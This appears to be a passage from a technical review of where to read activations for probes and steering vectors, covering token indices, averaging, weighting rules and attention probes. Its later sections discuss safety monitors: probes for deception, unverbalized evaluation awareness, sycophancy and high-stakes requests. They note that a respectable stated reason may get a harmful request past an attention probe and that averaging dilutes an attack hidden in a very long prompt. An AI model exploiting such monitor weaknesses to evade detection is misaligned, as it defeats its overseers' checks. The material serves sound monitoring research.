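The correction moved the read position away from the template, while Davarmanesh and colleagues got good results within it. The two findings are compatible because the right token depends on what the label describes. In the temporal-preference probes, the label described an option that someone else had written rather than a choice the model had made, and the option's final token is the first position where the whole option is available.

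The template tokens mattered more when Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked at the model's own choices. They offered the model investments such as $20,000 in six months or $500,000 in ten years and plotted its layer 31 activations, grouped by the option it chose. The two groups overlapped heavily at the end-of-turn marker but were clearly apart by "assistant", three tokens later. This is a visual pattern in two-dimensional plots, and they did not formally test the separation. It still suggests that a probe for the model's decision would do worse at the final word of the prompt, which worked so well for the written options.

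In other cases the template tokens are nearly interchangeable for a probe. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) used linear probes to predict how much a model prefers one task to others. In Gemma-3-27B, the correlation with measured preferences varied by only about 0.01 whether the probe read the end-of-turn marker, the token naming the assistant's role or the final line break. In the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, probes on the two later tokens did slightly better than those on the end-of-turn marker.

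The model didn't use every token around the turn boundary equally, even though the tokens were equally readable. The researchers showed Gemma two tasks in one order, then copied in the end-of-turn activations from a run with the order reversed. This flipped the model's choice in 56.9% of 9,611 cases. In a pilot, copying only the activations at the line break directly after the end-of-turn marker had no effect.

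The copied vector also encoded which slot to pick, not just which task was preferred. In a smaller test with 200 orderings, the flip rate was about 84% when both prompts contained the same two tasks, and still about 31% when the receiving prompt had two unrelated tasks. A probe trained on such pairs could learn the slot instead of the preference unless the data include both orders equally often.

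A small difference in probe performance is also not enough reason to prefer one token over its neighbour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which studies models that recognise a test without saying so, identifies the assistant header as the strongest place to read. The best of its ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.661 there across four benchmarks, compared with 0.641 for the best probe at the start of the reasoning. On two of those benchmarks, the confidence interval for the header probe included chance.

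If the vector will later be added at a single position, it should probably be read from the same kind of token. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) adds vectors to the cached keys and values instead of the residual stream. For most of its datasets, this worked best when the token read and the token edited were of the same kind, such as the line break after "assistant". The tokens have to be matched by role rather than index, because the index may differ between a long training prompt and a short test prompt.

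### How to check token indices

Most of these mistakes raise no error message, and a probe with 93% accuracy doesn't look broken. The following checks take a few minutes for a new model or template.

1. Print the complete token sequence of several prompts after applying the template, with each token's index counted from both ends. Use the exact settings of the experiment, including whether the template adds the assistant header.
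2. Look for a doubled start marker. Some software adds one when it tokenizes text that already contains it, which shifts every position counted from the start.
3. Locate the read position by content. For the last token of the user's message, find the end-of-turn marker that closes that message and step back one. Don't search for the first such marker, which may belong to a system message or an earlier turn.
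4. Check what the chosen token is in every example. If all the texts end in a full stop, the "last word" is a fixed token as well.
5. Repeat the check on a padded batch. With padding on the right, index −1 is a padding token for all but the longest prompts, and with padding on the left, positions counted from the start move.
6. Compare the input embeddings at the chosen position across prompts. In models such as Llama and Qwen, which don't add position information to the embeddings, identical vectors mean a fixed token.
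7. Change one word and compare activations. Replacing "France" with "Spain" should leave positions 1 to 10 unchanged up to rounding and change positions 11 to 17 in the later layers. Any other pattern means that the code's indices don't match the printed ones.
8. Fit the probe or vector at the last content token and at each template token, and compare them on validation data with the measure that matters for the application. Keep a separate test set for the winner, and describe the chosen token in words when reporting it.

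## What changes when more positions are averaged?

A researcher can average the vectors from several of the final tokens instead of using just one. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one position, but it also includes positions where the property's signal is weaker. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly the signal fades towards the start of the text and how much noise the positions share.

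### Signal and noise in the last k positions

A probe with a fixed direction can score every position in a text. Let the signal s_j be the probe's average score on positive texts minus its average score on negative texts, at the token j places before the last one. Suppose that within each class, the scores have a variance of 1 at every position and a correlation of r between any two positions in the same text. r is probably positive, because tokens in one text share a topic and a style.

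The mean of the last k scores has the signal

(s_0 + s_1 + … + s_(k−1)) / k.

Its variance is the sum of k variances of 1 and k(k−1) covariances of r, divided by k²:

(k + k(k−1) · r) / k² = (1 + (k−1) · r) / k.

Dividing the signal by the square root of this variance gives the separation d between the classes in standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A linear probe gives the same result whether we average the vectors before scoring or average the scores afterward, so the formula covers both.

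The table uses r = 0.3 and compares a signal that stays at 1 with one that shrinks by a fifth with each step back, s_j = 0.8^j.

| k | d, fading signal | AUROC | d, constant signal | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.760 | 1.00 | 0.760 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 0.785 | 1.24 | 0.810 |
| 4 | 1.07 | 0.776 | 1.45 | 0.848 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.723 | 1.61 | 0.872 |
| 16 | 0.52 | 0.643 | 1.71 | 0.886 |

With the fading signal, averaging two tokens is slightly better than using one, and averaging sixteen is much worse. With the constant signal, every extra token helps, but d never exceeds 1/√r, or 1.83 at r = 0.3, because averaging can't remove noise that all positions share. Averaging k positions reduces noise as much as averaging k/(1 + (k−1)r) independent ones, so at r = 0.3, 400 tokens are equivalent to only about 3.3 independent ones.

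The formula also shows when adding a second token helps. If the last token has a signal of 1, the one before it must have a signal of more than √(2(1+r)) − 1, which is 0.41 for independent noise, 0.61 for r = 0.3 and 0.95 for r = 0.9. When the noise in the two tokens is highly correlated, averaging therefore helps only if the earlier token is nearly as informative as the last.

Averaging may help less with real activations, because the property may lie along different directions at different positions. If the class differences at two tokens have the same length but are at right angles, their average is 0.71 times as long, which cancels the benefit of averaging independent noise. The steering results for fears and moods suggest that neighbouring template tokens can differ in this way.

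Averaging over positions reduces noise less when fitting a probe than when scoring a text with it. A difference in means already averages over hundreds of examples, which removes most of the noise even at a single position. Averaging more positions therefore mainly changes the resulting direction. When the probe scores one new text, there are no other examples to average over, so the noise at each position matters much more.

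### A wider read window on Llama 2

*Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (Hoscilowicz, Wiacek and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for averaging a few tokens. It extends Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), a 2023 method for making a model's answers more truthful. ITI works on the outputs of single attention heads instead of the residual stream. It trains a probe on each head's output at the last token of a question-answer pair, selects the heads with the most accurate probes, and adds a "truthful" direction to their outputs while the model runs.

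The extension, NL-ITI, replaces the linear probe with a small neural network, trains that network on the mean of the last few tokens, and also computes the added direction from a mean over several tokens. On LLaMA-2-7B, it worked best with four tokens for the probe and six for the direction. Hoscilowicz and colleagues call the last change "multi-token intervention", but the six tokens are the positions the method reads to compute the direction, and their number doesn't determine how many positions it edits.

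The method was tested on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. MC1 is the share of questions on which the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than any wrong answer. The KL divergence measures how much the intervention changes the model's predictions on ordinary web text.

| Version | MC1 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 33.54% | 0.00 |
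| ITI | 36.35% | 0.40 |
| Truth Forest, another extension of ITI | 39.30% | 0.22 |
| NL-ITI | 50.19% | 0.43 |
| NL-ITI without multi-token averaging | 40.75% | 1.40 |
| NL-ITI without the neural-network probe | 42.96% | 0.25 |

Averaging seems to add 9.4 percentage points, but the version without it also disturbed the model three times as much. In Hoscilowicz and colleagues' plots of MC1 against KL divergence, NL-ITI does best at a divergence of about 0.5, so a weaker edit might have helped the single-token version. They also chose the two window sizes by MC1 score on TruthfulQA and don't describe a separate set of questions for that choice, which tends to inflate the best score.

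The relative gains stated in the NL-ITI paper don't match its table. The paper reports a gain over ITI of more than 16% in one place and 13% in another, and a gain over Truth Forest of 10%. Based on the table, the relative gains are 38% and 28% respectively. The stated figures look like percentage points, since NL-ITI scores 13.8 points above ITI, 10.9 above Truth Forest and 16.7 above the model without any intervention.

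Widening the probe's window had a stronger effect than widening the direction's. This fits the noise argument, because the probe classifies individual examples while the direction is already an average over all of them. But the numbers four and six come from attention heads in a single 2023 model and are no guide to the residual stream of a current model.

### Seventeen concepts in three models

*POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) is a much broader benchmark that compares 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts, such as academic tone, film-review sentiment and hedging, in three base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Most passages are 300 to 500 tokens long. For each concept, Agarwal trained linear probes on about 700 positive and 700 negative passages with five-fold cross-validation, in which a probe trained on four fifths of the data scores the remaining fifth, and each fifth is scored once. The table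 gives the AUROC averaged over all concepts.

| Pooling rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.7768 | 0.7642 | 0.7509 | 0.7640 |
| Mean of last 4 | 0.7685 | 0.7690 | 0.7417 | 0.7597 |
| Mean of last 8 | 0.7675 | 0.7697 | 0.7443 | 0.7605 |
| Mean of last 16 | 0.7688 | 0.7752 | 0.7538 | 0.7659 |
| Mean of all tokens | 0.7673 | 0.7751 | 0.7676 | 0.7700 |
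| "Hierarchical" mean | 0.7802 | 0.7836 | 0.7758 | 0.7799 |
| Maximum in each dimension | 0.7506 | 0.7527 | 0.7393 | 0.7475 |

On average, the AUROC dips when the window grows from one token to four, then rises again. The trade-off can produce this shape if the signal is strongest at the last token and weaker but steady across the rest of the text. With s_0 = 1, a signal of 0.58 at every other token and r = 0.3, d falls from 1.00 to 0.98 at k = 2 and then rises towards 1.06.

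However, the last token scores 0.010 higher than the plain mean on Llama and 0.017 lower on Mistral. This difference may be due to the layer as much as the model, because the probes read layer 31 of Llama, at the very top, and layer 16 of Mistral, in the middle. Agarwal picked each layer by how well the plain mean scored there, which gives the mean a small advantage over the last token.

Agarwal also reports rank correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between layers as evidence that the leaderboard doesn't depend on the choice of layer. But these correlations are over all combinations of concept and rule. Scores range from below 0.4 to above 0.95 across concepts, while most rules score within 0.02 of each other, so the correlations mainly show that the same concepts are easy at different layers.

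Most of the gaps between rules are also too small to matter. The benchmark's minimum detectable effect for a single concept, set in advance, is 0.05. For an average over all 17 concepts, Agarwal counts differences above about 0.015 as reliable. The hierarchical mean's lead of 0.016 over the last token just exceeds this lower threshold, but the plain mean's lead of 0.006 doesn't.

Ranking the rules within each concept and model gives a similar result. The average rank is 4.70 for the hierarchical mean, 6.97 for the plain mean and 13.12 for the last token. Two rules differ significantly if their average ranks are at least about 8.07 apart, so the last token is significantly worse than the hierarchical mean but not significantly worse than the plain mean. This is only a rough check, because the ranks cover all 17 concepts and the significance test covers 11.

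### A winner that should be a tie

It is surprising that the hierarchical mean performed best, because it is almost the same as the plain mean. Agarwal defines it as cutting the passage into four segments of nearly equal length, averaging each, and averaging the four results. If the number of tokens is divisible by four, the result equals the plain mean. A passage of 301 tokens gives segments of 76, 76, 76 and 73, so each token in the last segment has a weight of 1/292 instead of 1/301, or about 3% more.

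A change this small can hardly explain the scores. For conditionality (passages with "if" clauses or similar constructions) on Llama, the plain mean scores 0.416 and the hierarchical mean scores 0.492. For deference, where passages of 8 to 128 tokens allow more unequal segments, the scores are almost the same, at 0.889 and 0.886.

Other entries also suggest that the code differs from the published definitions. The "first token" and "CLS" rules are both defined as the vector at position 1, but they average 0.50 and 0.66. A rule defined as reading one random token scores 0.877 on film-review sentiment in Llama, while the mean of all tokens scores 0.878. One random token from a long review is very unlikely to be as informative as the whole review. Until someone checks the code, the 0.7799 is weak evidence for averaging by segments.

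### Probes that score below chance

Another problem is that probes for five of the concepts score below chance. Averaged over models, the AUROC is 0.389 for causation, 0.405 for hedging, 0.408 for contrast and 0.412 for legal formality, and the fifth concept is negation density. Agarwal describes these scores as near chance and concludes that the models don't represent the concepts in a usable form at the chosen layers. But with 700 examples per class, the AUROC of a probe with no signal has a standard error of only about 0.015. A score of 0.39 is about seven standard errors below 0.5, so these probes are systematically ranking passages in the wrong order.

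A likely explanation is how the benchmark builds these concepts. The negatives come from the same sources as the positives, and for most of these concepts each negative is a positive passage with the relevant words removed or replaced. If the folds are random, a held-out passage's counterpart is in the training data with the opposite label four times out of five.

For a difference in means, the effect is easy to see. Suppose the positive x⁺ is one of n positive training passages and its negative twin x⁻ is in the test fold. The twin's score then contains the term

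(x⁺ · x⁻) / n,

which is large and positive because the two vectors are nearly the same. This pushes the negative passage towards the positive side. A positive test passage with a negative twin in training moves the other way. If the real signal is weak, the AUROC falls below 0.5.

Agarwal doesn't mention keeping pairs together in the folds, as Rios-Sialer and colleagues did for their temporal-preference probes.

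If this is the cause, averaging over whole passages should make the problem worse, because a few changed words hardly move the mean of 400 vectors. The conditionality scores on Llama, which also come from rewritten pairs, fit this pattern: 0.693 for the last token, 0.748 for the last 4, 0.693 for the last 8, 0.592 for the last 16 and 0.416 for the whole passage. This explanation remains a guess without a rerun that keeps the pairs together.

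Whatever the cause, the low scores distort the leaderboard. On Llama, the hierarchical mean raises the score for causation from 0.408 with the plain mean to 0.433, and the score for hedging from 0.417 to 0.441. Both increases raise the average, although neither probe detects anything.

On Llama, the last token beats the hierarchical mean on conditionality (0.693 against 0.492) and film-review sentiment (0.934 against 0.898), and trails it on frustration by only 0.007. These results contradict Agarwal's claim that the hierarchical mean's real advantage is on concepts of medium difficulty, where Agarwal says it beats the last token by 0.042 to 0.113 on every concept and model.

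The negative examples in the film-review set are separate reviews, not rewritten versions of the positive ones. On Llama, the AUROC falls from 0.934 for the last token to 0.911 for the last 4, 0.894 for the last 8, 0.893 for the last 16 and 0.878 for the whole passage, which is the pattern a fading signal would produce. Academic tone should be noticeable throughout a passage, but the last token alone already scores 0.997, so averaging has little room to improve the result, and the mean scores 0.9998.

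### When the last token does better

Sadeghi and Becker compared reading positions in an appendix to their study of probe and steering directions. They used two concepts, the truthfulness of answers to TruthfulQA questions and the sentiment of Yelp reviews. They kept all answers to a question on the same side of the split. They pooled only the answer or review tokens and left out special tokens.

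The baseline is their usual last-token probe. For mean pooling, they averaged each text's vectors and fitted a new direction to the averages. For max pooling, they kept the direction from the last token, scored every token with it and took the highest score. PoolBench's max pooling instead takes the largest value in each dimension before fitting the probe.

| Concept | Model | Last-token AUROC | Change with mean | Change with max |
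|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.957 | −0.016* | −0.051* |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.957 | −0.007 | −0.092* |
| Truthfulness | Gemma-3-12B | 0.969 | −0.013* | −0.101* |
| Sentiment | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.983 | +0.006 | −0.043* |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.968 | +0.015 | −0.078* |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | 0.982 | +0.009 | −0.054* |

An asterisk marks a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. The last token was significantly better in eight of the twelve comparisons and never significantly worse. Six of those eight comparisons were against max pooling, so they provide little evidence about averaging. The last token was significantly better than the mean only for truthfulness in two models, and by less than 0.02.

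Causal attention may explain why the concepts differ. If a true and a false answer begin with the same words, those positions add nothing to the difference in means but still count in the average. In a review, "terrible" in the first sentence can affect the vectors at every later position, so many more positions contain information about the label.

The two benchmarks still give different results for sentiment on Llama 3.1 8B. The mean gains 0.006 on Yelp reviews and loses 0.056 on the film reviews. The Yelp texts contain at most 120 words, while the film reviews have at least 300 tokens and more room for plot summary. The studies also use different layers (14 against 31) and different versions of the model, instruction-tuned in one and base in the other. Neither study varies these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters.

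### Why taking the maximum is risky

Scoring every token with a probe and keeping the maximum can go wrong in two ways. The first is that the probe is fitted at the last token but used at every position. Vectors at earlier positions have their own averages and spread, which a direction fitted at the last token doesn't take into account. Some tokens might score high in texts of both classes simply because of their position or the word they represent, and the maximum then picks out those tokens. Sadeghi and Becker limit their claim to this transfer from the last token to other positions, since they did not fit a direction on all token positions.

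Taking the maximum also adds noise, even when the direction suits every position. Suppose one token in a text of 100 has a signal of 2, the other 99 have none, and the noise is independent. A probe that reads only the token with the signal has an AUROC of 0.92. Taking the maximum over all 100 lowers it to about 0.62, because in most positive texts some uninformative token scores higher than the informative one. Taking the mean lowers it to 0.56.

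Taking the maximum across positions is a reasonable way to look for a brief signal whose position is unknown, such as one harmful sentence in a long document. If the researcher knows where the signal is, reading that position is better.

### Language and financial topics

*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* reports the clearest advantage for the mean, though it measures the accuracy of a steered model rather than of a probe. The study adds a language vector to help a model that sees worked examples in English and then a question in another language, such as Swahili. The vector is the difference between activations on parallel texts in the two languages. On maths problems with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the paper reports these averages over 12 languages.

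| Vector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.01% |
| Read from the last token | 59.92% |
| Read from the mean of all tokens | 65.87% |
| Random, scaled to the length of the mean-pooled vector | 62.43% |

The vector averaged over token positions beat the last-token vector in eleven languages and tied with it in Japanese. The last-token vector did worse than both no steering and random vectors. The paper suggests that the last token reflects punctuation and position more than language.

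The construction of the parallel texts makes this even more likely. For maths problems, both versions contain the same English reasoning, and only the language of the question differs. The last token comes at the end of the answer, so it and the words just before it may be the same in both versions. Any difference then has to come through attention to the earlier question. The mean, by contrast, includes the question tokens.

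The result therefore shows what happens when the property is mostly elsewhere in the text, and is not a general argument against the last token. It is also unclear whether the last-token vectors had their own search for the best layer and strength. If they used the settings chosen for the mean, part of the gap would be due to tuning.

In a study of company reports, *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) compared last-token, mean and max pooling and found that none was consistently best. They trained probes to recognise sentences about environmental, social and governance topics, using 2,000 labelled sentences for each topic and four models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. Their method fits one linear classifier per layer and combines the layers' scores.

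The best probe for environmental sentences read the last token and was 95.1% accurate. Max pooling worked best for social topics (92.2%) and governance (86.4%). Each figure is the highest from twelve combinations of model and pooling rule, with a confidence interval of ±1 to 1.5 points. When Hazenoot and colleagues instead chose the pooling rule for Llama on validation data, governance accuracy was 86.0%, 0.4 points lower. Differences this small give little reason to prefer one rule.

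The prompt wording may also make the last token more useful to read. Hazenoot and colleagues wrapped every sentence in a fixed statement meant to guide the model towards the topic. Such wording can lead the model to form a judgement by the end of the prompt, even if the topic is spread over the whole sentence. Changing the prompt can therefore change which positions are worth reading.

They also ran a test that naturally favors averaging. They built paragraphs with varying numbers of sentences about a topic and checked whether the score rose with that number. The probe's mean-pooled score tracked the number better than the last-token score of concept vectors from a recursive feature machine. The two methods differ in fitting as well as pooling, but the result makes sense. If topic sentences score 1, other sentences score 0, and all sentences are the same length, the mean score is the share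 of the paragraph that is about the topic. The maximum score would be 1 for any paragraph with at least one topic sentence.

### Training on every token with the text's label

Researchers can also use more positions by training the probe on every token separately instead of pooling them. They give each token the label of its text, so a positive passage of 400 tokens becomes 400 positive examples.

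A difference in means gives almost the same direction whether it averages over all tokens at once or first averages within each text. If all texts have the same length, the average over each class's tokens equals the average of its texts' mean vectors, so the direction is the same as with mean pooling. If lengths vary, longer texts count for more.

Logistic regression can give a different direction, because it relies less on dimensions that vary within a class. Across single tokens, that variation includes everything that changes from word to word, such as whether a token is a noun or a comma. Mean pooling averages out most of this variation, leaving mainly the differences between texts. Training on single tokens therefore suits a monitor that scores every token as the model writes, while training on pooled vectors suits a classifier that gives one score per text.

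Many of the token labels will be wrong in a sense. If a deceptive reply opens with "Thank you for your question", its first few tokens may be the same as those of an honest reply. Such tokens appear with both labels, so they make the probe less certain, but they don't necessarily change its direction.

Low accuracy on single tokens can also be misleading. Suppose 10 of 100 tokens have a signal of 2 standard deviations of the noise and the rest have none. Even a probe with the right direction has an AUROC of only 0.54 on single tokens. Averaging its scores over the whole text raises this to 0.92 if the noise is independent across tokens, but only to 0.60 if the noise is correlated at r = 0.3. A researcher who plans to average the scores should therefore evaluate the averages.

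The extra examples also add less information than their number suggests. If tokens in the same passage have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, 400 of them are equivalent to about 3.3 independent tokens, so the 560,000 tokens in 1,400 passages are equivalent to roughly 4,600. All tokens from a text have to stay on the same side of the train-test split, as do all texts in a matched pair.

### Choosing a window

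The evidence doesn't support a standard value of k, the number of tokens averaged. A researcher can compare the last 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens and the whole text on validation data without running the model again, but has to refit the probe for each window because a direction from the last token may not suit longer windows.

For matched true and false statements, the window shouldn't begin before the first word that differs. It should also leave out fixed tokens such as the start-of-text marker. If that marker always has the vector c, it adds c/T to the mean of a text with T tokens. This is c/50 for 50 tokens and c/100 for 100 tokens, so the mean contains information about the text's length. If deceptive replies in the training data happen to be longer than honest ones, a probe can use length instead of anything related to deception.

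## How can positions be weighted instead of averaged?

A mean gives every position in its window the same weight. Other rules favour some positions over others, and most of them fit one formula. Leaving out the layer and the constant b,

score = Σ weight(t) · (w · h(t)), summed over the positions t,

where w · h(t) is the probe's score for a single token. The table applies the common rules to a text of four tokens that score 0, 6, 1 and 1.

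| Rule | weight(t) | Weights depend on the text? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 1 at the last position n, 0 elsewhere | No | 1 |
| Mean of the last k | 1/k at each of the last k positions | No | 1 for k = 2, 2 for k = 4 |
| Exponential decay | α(1−α)^(n−t) | No | 1.5 for α = 0.5 |
| Softmax over scores | proportional to exp(w · h(t) / φ) | Yes | 3.31 for φ = 5 |
| Maximum | 1 at the highest-scoring token, 0 elsewhere | Yes | 6 |
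| Maximum over rolling windows | 1/m at each token of the highest-scoring run of m tokens | Yes | 3.5 for m = 2 |
| Attention probe | proportional to exp(q · h(t)) | Yes | depends on q |

Fixed weights depend only on a token's distance from the end. If the weights depend on the text instead, the same position can get nearly all the weight in one text and almost none in another.

Several of these rules are special cases of others. The softmax rule approaches the maximum as its temperature φ falls towards zero, and the mean as φ grows. An attention probe learns a query direction q in addition to w. It computes the mean when q = 0 and the softmax rule when q = w/φ.

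A few methods don't fit the formula. PoolBench takes the maximum in each dimension, which builds a vector whose entries come from different tokens. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) includes covariance pooling, which records how pairs of dimensions vary together across the text. Among the rules Agarwal compares, one takes its weights from the model itself, using the average attention each token receives at the chosen layer. This requires no training but assumes that the model attends to the tokens that carry the property.

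### The best fixed weights

Suppose a researcher has a direction w and wants one fixed weight for each of the last k positions. In the signal-and-noise model from the discussion of averaging, let s be the list of signals at those positions, C the covariance matrix of the noise in their scores, and g the list of weights. The weighted score has a signal of gᵀs and a variance of gᵀCg, so the separation between the classes is

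d = gᵀs / √(gᵀCg).

Setting the derivative with respect to g to zero gives

(gᵀCg) · s = (gᵀs) · Cg.

Both brackets are plain numbers, so Cg must be proportional to s. The best weights and the separation they achieve are therefore

g ∝ C⁻¹s and d = √(sᵀC⁻¹s).

This is the textbook rule for the best linear classifier, applied to positions instead of to the dimensions of the residual stream.

For two tokens with signals of 1 and 0.8, noise variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.3, C⁻¹s is proportional to (1 − 0.3 × 0.8, 0.8 − 0.3 × 1) = (0.76, 0.50), which gives weights of about 0.60 and 0.40. Compared with the plain mean, these weights raise the separation from 1.116 to 1.129 and the AUROC from 0.785 to 0.788, a difference too small to notice in an experiment.

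The gain is small because d is flat near its peak. Moving the weights slightly away from their best values lowers d in proportion to the square of the error, so weights of 0.50 and 0.50 are nearly as good as 0.60 and 0.40. The mean is close to the best choice whenever the signals are similar and the noise is only moderately correlated.

The gain is large when one position has little signal but shares most of its noise with another. Suppose the signals are 1 and 0 and the noise correlation is 0.9. The weights are then proportional to 1 and −0.9, and the separation is 2.29, compared with 1.00 for the first token alone and 0.51 for the mean. The corresponding AUROCs are 0.95, 0.76 and 0.64. The second token carries no information about the property, but its score reflects the topic and style that both tokens share, so subtracting it removes their effect from the first token's score.

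The fading signal from the earlier table, 0.8^j at j tokens from the end with r = 0.3, shows both situations. These are the separations for different weights over the last 16 tokens.

| Weights | d |
|---|---|
| Equal | 0.52 |
| Last token only | 1.00 |
| Equal on the last two, zero elsewhere | 1.12 |
| Halved with each step back | 1.14 |
| Best weights without negative values | 1.16 |
| Best weights of any sign | 1.46 |

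Choosing a short window gives nearly all the gain available from positive weights. Giving the ten earliest tokens negative weights adds a further gain by making them a baseline for the text.

Whether this works on real activations depends on how well the researcher can estimate the covariance matrix C. For 16 positions, C contains 136 different variances and covariances, and estimation errors matter most when the weights have opposite signs and large values cancel. A safer version scores each position separately and fits a regularised logistic regression to the k scores. Fixed weights also require the token at a given distance from the end to play roughly the same role in every text, which is true of template tokens but not of the tenth-to-last word in a user's message.

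### A query that learns where to look

If the relevant words can appear anywhere, the weights have to depend on the text. An attention probe uses one direction, q, to determine how much a token counts and another, w, to determine whether it raises or lowers the score.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) plots how tokens in individual prompts score on the query and on w. In a prompt about money laundering, "money" and "launder" score high on both, and the probe classifies the prompt as high-stakes. In another prompt, "jammer" scores high on w, but the query puts the most weight on "research" and "purposes", and the probe classifies the prompt as low-stakes. The probe can therefore use context to discount an alarming word, but a user may also be able to get a harmful request past it by giving a respectable reason.

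McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to find conversations in which a model's actions or output could have serious real-world consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes at layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, on about 8,000 texts written by GPT-4o, and tested them on six datasets from other sources. They compared six rules for combining token positions: the last token, the mean, the maximum, the maximum over windows of 40 tokens, softmax with a temperature of 5, and attention.

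Attention, softmax and the mean did best, with small differences among them. Attention had the highest average AUROC on the development data, while softmax was slightly ahead on the test data. The last token did consistently poorly. The two maximum rules nearly matched the best three on one dataset of medical dialogues, perhaps because a few specific words determine the stakes there.

McKenzie and colleagues explain the ranking by noting that the stakes often depend on every token of a conversation. This explanation is incomplete, because the last token can also attend to every earlier token. The model must also fail to gather information about the stakes into the last token's vector, which is plausible for a property that nobody asked it to judge.

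In a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) found a similar pattern for high-stakes conversations and the opposite for sycophancy. These are the AUROCs for each probe on data unlike its training data.

| Probe | High-stakes conversations | Sycophancy about arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Best last-token probe | 0.687 | 0.879 |
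| Best mean-pooled probe | 0.774 | below all last-token and attention probes |
| Attention probe | 0.755 | among the best three |

The structure of the sycophancy data explains the reversal. A user who claims to be a professor states a belief, and the reply repeats or corrects it in a fixed sentence, so the two kinds of reply differ mainly in the final word. Averaging mixes that word with a dozen others that are nearly the same in both. In one example, the attention probe put 38% of its weight on the answer word, which may explain why it performed almost as well as the last-token probe without anyone specifying which position to read.

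Fixed text can dilute a mean even when the property is spread across many tokens. Bajwa and Poesio found that template tokens made up 53% of their high-stakes training texts and removed them before pooling.

### More heads and a position bias

In a 2025 post on attention probes, EleutherAI, a research group, extends the design in two ways. The first is a learned number β that favours early or late positions:

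weight(t) ∝ exp(q · h(t) + β · t).

With q = 0 and a positive β, the weights decay exponentially. As β grows without limit, all the weight moves to the last token. One probe can therefore represent the last token, the mean and everything in between, depending on the values learned in training. The second extension uses several heads, each with its own q, β and w, and adds up their scores. Softmax weights can't be negative, but one head can score the relevant words while another subtracts the background, as the best fixed weights did in the example above.

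EleutherAI tested these probes at three layers each of Google's Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. It used eleven text classification datasets, covering topics such as banking questions and news, and a second collection from the study *Neurons in a Haystack*. Probing the mean over tokens generally worked better than probing the last token on the eleven datasets, but generally worse on the second collection.

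Attention probes with eight heads beat the mean on most of the eleven datasets, while those with one head gave mixed results. On the second collection, even one head beat the mean, but eight heads were not clearly better than the last token. EleutherAI concludes that attention probes mostly match whichever simple rule suits the dataset, the mean or the last token. This helps when a researcher doesn't know which rule to use, but it is a smaller benefit than one might expect from the probes' extra flexibility.

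The optimiser explains part of the differences in the probes' performance. EleutherAI's mean probes did better when trained with LBFGS, a method suited to small problems, than with AdamW, the usual choice for neural networks. The eight-head probe always beat the mean probe trained with AdamW, but it did not always beat the one trained with LBFGS. A researcher who trains every probe with the same settings may therefore credit the pooling rule with a gain that comes from the optimiser.

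### Why learned weights need more data

An attention probe with one head has twice as many parameters as a mean probe (16,384 instead of 8,192 in Llama-3.3-70B), but the number of parameters matters less than the query's ability to concentrate weight on a few positions. If a rare word happens to appear in several positive training texts and no negative ones, a mean probe can give it only a small share of the score. An attention probe can put nearly all the weight on that word and classify those texts perfectly, which doesn't help it classify new texts.

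When McKenzie and colleagues varied the amount of training data, the mean probe was the strongest on small datasets, and softmax and attention probes overtook it only with more data. In EleutherAI's second collection, the attention probe also sometimes did worse than the simpler last-token probe. The last-token probe is a special case of the attention probe, so this could not happen with perfect training on unlimited data.

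Class imbalance can also hurt attention probes. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), attention probes for harmful content did consistently worse than mean-pooled linear probes across six models and two datasets. Balancing the classes helped substantially. Attention probes also came close to the mean-pooled probes when they read ordinary activations instead of the paper's transformed features, so the attention mechanism alone did not cause the gap.

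Starting training with the query at or near zero is a sensible precaution, because the probe then begins as a mean and moves away from it only as far as training on the labels requires. EleutherAI does this, and so does *ReLope* (2026), a method for predicting whether a model that reads images and text will answer correctly. Training from several random seeds shows how much a result varies by chance. Bajwa and Poesio average the scores of three seeds. If an attention probe doesn't beat the mean on held-out texts by more than the spread between seeds, the mean is the better choice.

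### What happens when the text grows longer

Probes are usually trained on short texts but have to monitor much longer ones. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied this problem at Google DeepMind while developing probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 3,175 prompts, nearly all short. To test the probes on long prompts, they placed short requests before, after or between whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

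Averaging scores over all tokens can hide an attack in a long prompt. A 500-token attack makes up half of a 1,000-token prompt but 0.06% of a 900,000-token prompt. If its tokens score 10 points higher than the surrounding code, they raise the mean by 5 points in the short prompt and by 0.006 points in the long one.

An attention probe delays this dilution without preventing it. Suppose q · h(t) is 5 higher for the tokens of the request than for all other tokens. Each of them then gets e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of an ordinary token. In the short prompt, the request receives

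500 × 148 / (500 × 148 + 500), or 99% of the weight.

In the long prompt, the last term in the denominator is 899,500, so the share falls to 8%. A query that looks perfectly selective on the training data can therefore be far too weak for a long document.

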